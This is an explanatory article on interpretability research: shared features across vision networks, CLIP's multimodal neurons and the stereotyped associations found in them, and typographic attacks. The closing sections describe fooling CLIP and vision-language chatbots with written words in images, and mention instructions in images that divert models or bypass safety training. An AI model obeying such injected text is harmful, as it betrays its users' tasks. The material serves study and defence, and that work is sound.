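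A camera focused on an object often blurs the background, so a change in detail is a useful clue to where the object ends. Of the 20 mixed3b neurons most strongly connected to these detectors, eight help detect boundaries. Later neurons often respond in much the same way whichever side has the finer texture.

Similar families appear in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29 and 33 percent of the way through the network. The researchers also factorized the weights in AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and InceptionV3 and found the same fine and coarse components. This is the closest the team came to its own standard of proof, because both the neurons and their construction match. But the researchers judged the matches by eye, and all the networks were convolutional classifiers trained on photographs.

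Olah and colleagues had written that it would be extremely strong evidence for universality if biologists found a feature that had first been predicted from artificial networks. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reported something similar in mice. The researchers recorded neurons while mice viewed 5,100 photographs, then trained a network to predict each neuron's response. They used the network to synthesize 20 images per neuron, as different from one another as possible, each predicted to produce at least 85 percent of the neuron's strongest response. When they showed these images to the mice, the neurons' responses averaged 75 percent of their strongest.

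Many of the neurons had receptive fields with two parts. One part responded to any patch of a preferred texture and the other only to a fixed pattern. In about three quarters of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons, the texture part preferred finer detail than the other part. Ding and colleagues compared these neurons to high-low frequency detectors. The match is partial, because the difference in detail is only a tendency in the mouse neurons, and their fixed pattern has no obvious counterpart in InceptionV1. Much of the evidence on boundaries also comes from the predictive network rather than live recordings. Still, the artificial detectors were found first, and few people would have predicted them.

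### Branches and stripes

InceptionV1 divides most of its layers into parallel branches, which cannot exchange information until they rejoin. Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) found in *Branch Specialization* that related neurons gather in the same branch. All nine neurons in mixed3a that distinguish black-and-white from colour are in a branch with 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. If neurons were placed at random, the chance of this would be below $(1/8)^9$, or less than one in 100 million. All 30 curve-related neurons in mixed3b are in a branch with 96 of that layer's 480 neurons. The researchers noticed these groups before calculating the odds, so the odds overstate the evidence against chance, but not by enough to matter.

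Filter size alone does not seem to explain the curves. These branches have larger filters than their neighbours, but the corresponding branch in mixed3a has equally large filters, and colour detectors formed there instead.

AlexNet's designers had seen something similar after splitting its first layers between two GPUs. One half filled with black-and-white Gabor filters and the other with colour detectors. Voss's team got the same division when it retrained AlexNet, when it split the early layers of other architectures, and when it trained on Places. To find out whether branching creates the grouping, the team looked at networks whose early layers have no branches. It took the absolute values of the weights between the first two layers and decomposed them as

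$$|W|=U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

First-layer neurons with similar entries in the leading columns of $U$ tend to connect to the same neurons in the next layer. In InceptionV1, the first column separated colour from black-and-white, and the second seemed to track frequency. This grouping exists even without branches, which only make it visible. The team predicted that four branches would also sort neurons by frequency. In a small network with four branches, one branch held high-frequency black-and-white patterns, one held low-frequency colour, and the other two fell in between.

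Polysemantic neurons made InceptionV1's later layers harder to study. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on mixed4a to mixed4e, keeping the 32 strongest features for each activation vector. In four of the five layers, the branch with the largest filters specialized in animals, moving from poses to body parts and species. The specialization is looser than in the early layers. For animal parts in mixed4d, that branch supplied only about 40 to 60 percent of a feature. These are selected examples from a single network, so they extend the finding to deeper layers but don't test whether different networks learn the same features.

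*Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss and colleagues, 2021) traced another recurring structure to the way some networks process position. In the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19, the weights form horizontal stripes so regular that the team took them for a bug. These networks average each channel over the whole image before classifying it, which discards position. AlexNet doesn't do this, and it has no stripes. The team suspected that the stripes preserve some information about vertical position.

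The team built a simplified network that reliably formed stripes and changed one thing at a time. Rotating the training images by 90 degrees made the stripes vertical. Removing the averaging eliminated them, but it also gave the final layer 49 times as many parameters, and the network overfitted. Averaging only along the horizontal axis removed the stripes from the last layer but, to the team's surprise, not from the layer before it. Rotation had the same effect in all three standard networks. Removing the averaging eliminated the stripes in two of them, but not in VGG19. Networks can therefore share a structure because they share a design choice and a kind of training image, and some shared features may have similarly specific causes.

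### A network that learned from a video game

Hilton and colleagues looked at a very different source of training data in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). They trained a network by trial and error to play CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels in which the agent dodges buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin. The network chooses actions and also outputs a value, roughly its estimated chance of finishing the level. If $F$ computes this value from the activations $a$ of a middle layer, the contribution of activation $i$ is

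$$a_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha a)\,d\alpha$$

These contributions add up to the value minus $F(0)$. By grouping channels with similar contributions, the researchers found directions for coins, buzzsaws and enemies.

They tested the labels by editing the weights so that the next layer could no longer read a chosen direction $v$:

$$a\;\mapsto\; a-\frac{v\cdot a}{\|v\|^2}\,v$$

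Without the buzzsaw direction, the agent hit buzzsaws in 12.76 percent of 10,000 levels, up from 0.37 percent, while other failures hardly changed. But when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible to the unedited agent, it hit them in 32.2 percent of levels, so the edited network must still have detected some buzzsaws by other means. A similar edit for enemies moving left raised failures caused by those enemies from 0.16 to 4.69 percent.

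Interpretable features were concentrated in this layer, which deals with objects, and CoinRun rearranges objects at random. The researchers proposed that features become interpretable at whatever level of abstraction the training data vary. To test this, they chose seven different numbers of game levels and trained two agents on each number. Two researchers then rated the features without being told how many levels the agent had trained on. On average, they rated 20 percent of features interpretable for agents trained on 100 levels and 84 percent for agents trained on 100,000. The share of new levels the agents could finish rose from about 63 to 99 percent. The raters could sometimes guess the number of training levels from the graphs, and they stopped rating once the trend looked clear. Hilton and colleagues called the hypothesis "highly unproven".

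The network's early layers provide better evidence about universality. CoinRun has only a handful of visual patterns, and the low-level features seemed to be mostly memorized combinations of colours. If so, a convolutional network won't necessarily develop the usual families of visual features when its task doesn't require them.

### Shared features in newer models

Later researchers learned a single set of features for several models instead of matching features by eye. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an autoencoder trained jointly on three vision models, DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT. DINOv2 learned from unlabelled images, SigLIP learned from images with captions, and ViT was a classifier. Some features were active for one model, some for two and some for all three. The researchers took the 1,000 features that most often fired together and compared them with features from autoencoders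 trained on each model separately. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the average similarity was 0.65 for DINOv2, 0.52 for ViT and 0.40 for SigLIP. The overlap was partial even among the features most likely to be universal, and it was smallest for the model trained with language.

In language models, *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a larger overlap. Its researchers translated the activations of four models into a common space and trained one autoencoder there, with 32,768 features of which 32 could be active at a time. For two models reading the same text, with sets of active features $A$ and $B$, the overlap was

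$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}\approx 0.59\text{ to }0.61$$

which means that about 24 of the 32 features matched. A fifth model, OLMo, did equally well although the autoencoder had never seen its activations. But the adapters that do the translating exist to make the models comparable. The result shows that a good translation exists, which is weaker than finding the same features in untouched activations.

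*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) gives a reason translation might be necessary. In its experiments, small transformers that differed only in their random starting point learned features that matched only after a rotation of the whole activation space. This fits with the team's finding that individual neurons matched across image classifiers. Those classifiers set negative values to zero one neuron at a time, which gives single neurons a special role, whereas a transformer's main activation space has no such preferred axes.

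### Shared circuits

Networks trained on arithmetic allow a stricter test, because researchers can write down the whole computation. The standard task is to find the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $n$. For each of several frequencies $f$, trained networks place each number $a$ on a circle at an angle $\theta_a=2\pi fa/n$. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues reported that some networks then add the angles, while others add the two points as vectors. They called these methods the Clock and the Pizza. The difference looked like a counterexample to universality, since the task and data were the same.

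In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued that both are versions of one procedure. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and a number of frequencies proportional to $\log n$ is enough to identify the right one. They found this pattern in transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. Different networks can more easily fit a description this abstract, so the agreement is weaker evidence than matching weights would be.

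A follow-up by much of the same group made a more specific claim. Most first-layer neurons compute roughly $\cos(\theta_a+\phi)+\cos(\theta_b+\phi')$ before the cut at zero. If $\phi=\phi'$, this equals

$$\cos\phi\,(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b)-\sin\phi\,(\sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b)$$

so all the neurons with a given frequency are mixtures of the same two numbers, the coordinates of the Pizza's vector sum. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded a Clock and a Pizza network that Zhong's team had published. In both, two dimensions explained more than 99 percent of the variation within a group of neurons. The supposed Clock was a Pizza. Architecture still had some influence, because a network that received the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, needed four dimensions.

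Circuits in language models have matched less well. DistilGPT2 is a smaller network trained to reproduce GPT-2's outputs, which should favour similar circuits. But *Distilled Circuits* reports that such student models reorganize, compress and discard parts of their teachers. A smaller network has to drop something, but the result still shows that similar outputs are poor evidence of similar circuits.

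It is also hard to say what counts as the circuit in even one model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) used different sets of inputs to find circuits in each of five language models, then kept only the connections common to all of a model's circuits. These shared connections retained 71.4 percent of the full circuits' accuracy in Pythia-70m, but 13.7 percent in the much larger Pythia-1.4b. Two networks could therefore appear to have different circuits merely because researchers tested them on different inputs.

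### Shared representations

Other researchers compare whole layers without identifying any features. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that increasingly capable models converge on one statistical picture of the world, whatever their architecture or type of data. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that much of the apparent convergence came from the measurements. Wider layers score higher by chance, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. After correcting for both, they found little evidence that the overall arrangement of inputs converges. Models still agreed on which inputs are close neighbours, but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that this contrast mixes two distinctions, local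 versus global structure and relationships versus exact distances, and tests them separately.

Two networks could agree perfectly on distances and still have different neurons or circuits. Rotating a layer's activations mixes its neurons together without changing any distance, and different computations can produce the same arrangement of activations.

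## Neurons in CLIP, and how the team found ways to fool image models

Most of the team's work on InceptionV1 studied one family of neurons at a time, but a photograph activates many neurons at once. In March 2019 Olah and Schubert, with Shan Carter and others at Google, published a way to survey these combinations in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong et al., 2019). They ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded the activations of all the neurons in a layer at one random position in each photograph. The UMAP algorithm then placed these million lists of numbers on a flat map, with similar lists close together. The researchers laid a grid over the map, averaged the activations in each cell, and used feature visualization to draw a picture of each average. In the atlas of one middle layer, pictures of fur give way to animal legs,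 then to bare ground, beaches and open water.

To connect the map with the network's answers, they estimated how much the activations $h$ at one position support a class $c$:

$$h\cdot\nabla_h s_c$$

Here $s_c$ is the network's score for the class, so the formula multiplies each activation by the rate at which the score rises with it. The researchers could then compare the parts of the atlas that support two similar classes. When they compared "great white shark" with "grey whale", they found something that looked like a baseball on the shark side. The network seemed to use one detector for both red stitching and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's answer changed to "great white shark", and a larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

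Patches of this kind, tested on 1,000 images of the relevant class, produced the intended mistake about two times in five. OpenAI reported that adding noodles to the corner of a picture made the network label a frying pan as a wok 45 percent of the time, and that some other patches worked up to 93 percent of the time. The noodles work because of a correlation in the training photographs, and the baseball works because one detector has two uses. Patches designed by an optimizer are far more reliable than either. The team also chose which comparisons to test, and some promising patches had no effect. Still, people had predicted specific errors by looking inside the network, which is what Olah hoped auditors would do.

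### Useful features that break easily

Adversarial examples, in which tiny changes to the pixels fool a network, are harder to explain this way. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues argued that classifiers rely partly on patterns people can't see, which do predict the right label but which small changes can reverse. Distill published a discussion of their paper that included two comments by Gabriel Goh.

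Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, asked what such patterns might look like. In this debate a feature is any function $f$ of the pixels, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. If the two classes have labels $y=1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful when $y f(x)$ is high on average. It is robustly useful when the average stays high after an adversary has made the worst possible small change $\delta$ to each image. For a linear feature $f(x)=a^{\top}x/\|a\|_\Sigma$, where $\|a\|_\Sigma$ is the standard deviation of $a^{\top}x$, Goh showed that

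$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big]=\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]-\varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

The first term on the right is the feature's usefulness. The second is how much of that usefulness an adversary can remove, where $\|a\|_*$ measures how strongly the feature reacts to a small change.

Goh applied this to small photographs of trucks and frogs. The features that tracked fine detail were both less useful and less robust, and no single feature in his basic set was useful but fragile. He could build such a feature either by adding up many fragile features that each predict the label slightly, or by mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. The mixture meets Ilyas and colleagues' definition even though neither of its parts is both fragile and useful, so the definition is too loose. They agreed, but replied that their experiments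 excluded this case.

Goh's other comment, *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), examined those experiments. Ilyas and colleagues had altered images to fool a classifier, labelled them with the wrong answers, and trained new networks on them. The new networks still did well on ordinary images. Goh checked whether robust cues had leaked into the altered images by training a linear model on robust features alone. When the wrong labels were random, his model reached 23.5 percent accuracy, compared with 88 percent for the original result, so robust cues explained at least part of it. When all images from a class were given the same wrong label, his model reached only 6.81 percent, below the 10 percent expected from guessing. He found no leakage there, and concluded that features people would not recognize could plausibly explain most of the result, which would be a problem for explaining a classifier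 entirely through features that people can name.

### Spider-Man and Halle Berry

Goh next studied much more recognizable features in CLIP, a model OpenAI had introduced in January 2021. CLIP consists of one network for images and one for text. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned images from the internet to pick out which of 32,768 pieces of text belonged with each image. Users can therefore make a classifier by writing a list of categories and seeing which one CLIP matches best with a picture.

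While looking through dataset examples from the image network, Goh and Michael Petrov found a neuron that responds to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of him, and the written word "spider". In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) compared it with a famous 2005 finding by Quiroga and colleagues, who had recorded a neuron in a patient's brain that fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her, and her written name. Goh's team called neurons that respond to photographs, drawings and text multimodal. InceptionV1's person detector, by contrast, responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings or text.

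The comparison has limits. Quiroga connected his finding to memory, but the claim about CLIP does not involve memory. The CLIP neurons also respond to whatever is associated with their subject, so a Barack Obama neuron fires weakly for Michelle Obama. Most people whom CLIP can recognize have no neuron of their own, and CLIP represents each of them with several neurons. Goh and colleagues worried that the term "concept neuron" would lead people to read too much into the neurons. They preferred to think of them as visual versions of the topics that language models learn.

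A neuron that responds to faces, logos and words is difficult to draw, because ordinary feature visualization tends to blend these together or show only one. The team's solution, faceted feature visualization, steers the drawing toward a chosen theme. The researchers collect images of the theme, such as faces, and train a linear probe to distinguish them from other images using the activations $g(x)$ of an early layer. If $f$ computes the neuron's activation from that layer and $w$ holds the probe's weights, they look for the image $x$ that maximizes

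$$f(g(x))+w^{\top}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The gradient $\nabla f$ filters out early activations that fit the theme but have no effect on the neuron. With the face theme, neurons for emotions produced smiles, tears and wide eyes.

To estimate how many neurons were interpretable, the team checked 50 from the image network's final convolutional layer. It judged 76 percent interpretable and 18 percent polysemantic, with each meaning interpretable, and could not explain the remaining 6 percent. Because the sample was small, the 95 percent confidence interval for the interpretable share is wide, from 64 to 88 percent. The researchers were also judging their own explanations. Some polysemantic neurons had odd links between their meanings. One responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, perhaps because the words have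 similar spellings, though the team could not rule out coincidence.

### The Trump neuron

Donald Trump was the only person for whom the team found a neuron in every CLIP model it examined. Cammarata sorted about 650 images into categories, using the same blind labelling as for the curve detectors. More than 90 percent of the images that activated the neuron above 30 standard deviations from zero were related to Trump. The neuron fires less strongly for people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence. A very strong activation is therefore a reliable sign of Trump, but the team sampled images by activation, so the results do not show how many pictures of him the neuron misses.

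The labelling also showed, unexpectedly, that images about black and gay rights gave strongly negative values before the network set them to zero. There were only four such images, so the researchers searched the web for "black rights" and "gay rights" and tested the top ten results for each. These results gave values roughly 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero, with rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. among the lowest.

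### How CLIP represents an emotion

English has many more words for emotions than CLIP's image network has neurons for them. To see how the network copes, Goh and colleagues approximated the score for a match between an image and a text as

$$\text{score}\approx\frac{x_{\text{img}}^{\top}\,W\,x_{\text{text}}}{\|x_{\text{img}}\|\,\|x_{\text{text}}\|}$$

where $x_{\text{img}}$ holds the activations of the image neurons, $x_{\text{text}}$ represents the text, and $W$ is a matrix of weights. Once the text is fixed, $Wx_{\text{text}}$ gives every image neuron a weight. The team calculated these weights for prompts such as "I am feeling jealous", then looked for the few neurons that best distinguished each emotion from the others.

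Jealousy combined a neuron for success with one for grumpiness. Boredom combined relaxed and grumpy neurons, and surprise combined celebration and shock neurons. The researchers fed the network a blank image, artificially raised the top neuron in each combination, and confirmed that the score for the emotion went up, showing that these neurons affect the result. The combinations look simpler than the raw weights because the team removed some text-related neurons by hand.

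The team also built an ImageNet classifier that used an average of only three CLIP neurons for each of 1,000 classes. The correct class was among its top five predictions 56.4 percent of the time.

### Stereotypes

Some of the emotion recipes were disturbing. The one for "confident" included a neuron for being overweight, and the one for "pressured" included a neuron for Asian culture. The team also found a neuron that responded to pictures of the words "terrorism", "attack" and "horror", but also to "Islam" and "Muslim". A neuron for immigration responded to Latin America.

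To check that the link between terrorism and Islam wasn't a quirk of one neuron, the researchers compared the whole layer's response to different written words. They fed in an image of each word $u$, recorded the activations $a(u)$, and subtracted the average over 10,000 English words:

$$v_u=a(u)-\bar a,\qquad \text{similarity}(u,u')=\frac{v_u\cdot v_{u'}}{\|v_u\|\,\|v_{u'}\|}$$

The similarity between "Terrorist" and "Muslims" was 0.52, the highest for any word that didn't contain "terror". Without the subtraction, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" have a similarity of about 0.98, mostly because both images show black letters on a white background.

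Looking only at a neuron's strongest responses can hide this kind of problem. One of CLIP's Africa neurons fires most strongly for flags and country names, so it looks like a geography neuron. But when the team labelled more than 400 images across all activation levels, it found that the medium activations, which are much more common, were mainly about ethnicity.

Kahn (2021) reported the findings for Fortune in *Researchers are peering inside computer brains. What they’ve found will surprise you*. They included a neuron that fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. Google's photo-tagging software had made a notorious error of the same kind. "I think you definitely see a lot of stereotyping in the model," Goh told him. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, thought a fairly small number of extra training examples could break such associations.

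These findings don't measure how often CLIP treats people unfairly. Goh and colleagues pointed out that a neuron for a sensitive topic need not make a network prejudiced. A neuron that responds to hate speech, for example, could help match a hateful image with a caption that condemns it. The emotion recipes are stronger evidence of bias than the neurons alone, because they show that the network uses these neurons in its scores. But the 0.52 similarity comes from pictures of words, and the team did not test whether CLIP was more likely to match photographs of Muslims with captions about terrorism. The absence of a neuron is also a poor guide to behaviour. The team found no neuron for San Francisco, but CLIP can recognize the city and often the neighbourhood.

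### An apple labelled "iPod"

The team tested how written text affected CLIP's behaviour. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that it was learning to read and suggested trying to fool it with words. The researchers stuck a handwritten note saying "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. According to Gizmodo, it was more confident in this answer than it had been about the plain apple. The team called this a typographic attack. It requires no programming or access to the model, and the researchers noted that a six-year-old could do it.

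Chelsea Voss ran a larger test. An automated program pasted a word onto 1,000 ImageNet photographs, in the same eight places each time, and counted how often the answer changed to the intended class. For a linear probe on CLIP's activations, which had classified 74.2 percent of the images correctly before the attack, the results were:

| Intended class | Added text | Pixels changed | Success rate |
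|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | "trash" | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | "shark" | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | "meow" | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | three dollar signs | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The article separately gives a best success rate of 97 percent, with about 7 percent of the pixels changed, but that success rate is not among these results.

The researchers found "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs by looking for neurons that were sensitive to text. The piggy bank neuron, for instance, also responds to "price" and "cheap". They found "shark" by trying the names of ImageNet classes. Looking at neurons therefore helped but was not essential, since anyone who knows that CLIP responds to written words could guess that "trash" might work. The baseball example is better evidence that looking inside a model is useful, because few people would have thought of it.

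The press picked up the apple example. TechNewsWorld's *AI Vision System Hoodwinked by Pen and Paper* presented it as support for people who doubt that computers should drive cars. The Decoder reported OpenAI's view that the weakness was peculiar to CLIP and came from training on images and text together. Within days, *Pixels still beat text* (2021) showed that the older kind of attack, which makes barely visible changes to the pixels, was still stronger. It could override a misleading sticker and make CLIP choose a third class that matched neither the object nor the word.

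### Newer models and defences

The weakness was common among models trained like CLIP. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, photographed 1,162 objects beside sticky notes with an unrelated word on them, then made copies with the words covered up. They tested whether 99 such models would pick the object or the word as the label. Accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points when the word was visible, and OpenAI's original CLIP models did especially badly. One of them dropped from 99 to 34 percent, choosing the word about two times in three. Larger models were no more resistant, but models with the same architecture scored from 68 to 92 percent depending on their training data.

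Many chatbots that accept images contain an image network of this kind. The LLaVA models use one of OpenAI's, and a small LLaVA model's score fell from 98 to 40 percent. A version with a much larger language model scored 85 percent, so the language model can apparently make up for some of the image network's errors. GPT-4o lost about 3 points, and Claude Sonnet 4 about 8.

Sticky notes with random words are an easy test, however. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) found that GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, was right 99 percent of the time on the sticky-note photographs. It was right only 54.8 percent of the time on a benchmark where a vision-language model had written misleading text to suit each image. Some of those mistakes may have had nothing to do with the text. In a separate test on two other models, they confirmed that the meaning of the words affected accuracy much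 more than their appearance. Accuracy under attack was 57 percent. It rose to 65 percent when they blurred, rotated or otherwise restyled the words, and to 87 percent when they removed or changed the meaning, close to the 89 percent on clean images.

Several defences change CLIP itself. Defense-Prefix learns a special token to put before the class names, and PAINT averages the weights of the original model with those of a retrained one. Dyslexify is closer to the Clarity team's approach. Its developers traced how information about text travels through CLIP's image network, identified the attention heads (components of the network) that carry it, and switched them off without any retraining. In tests by Lu and colleagues, this raised accuracy under attack from about 37 to 65 percent. The result suggests that CLIP's ability to read depends on parts of the network that engineers can locate and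 remove.

People who use a commercial model cannot edit its components, so Lu and colleagues designed a defence that changes only the image. It replaces suspicious text with an irrelevant word, then with a different one, and accepts the new answer only if both edited images lead to it. On the tailored attacks, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy rose from 54.8 to 76.7 percent. However, the defence can remove text needed to answer a question. With it, another model, Qwen2.5-VL, kept only about 80 percent of its original score on ordinary questions about signs and other writing. Besides false labels, attackers now also use written instructions, which can divert a model from the user's task or bypass its safety training.
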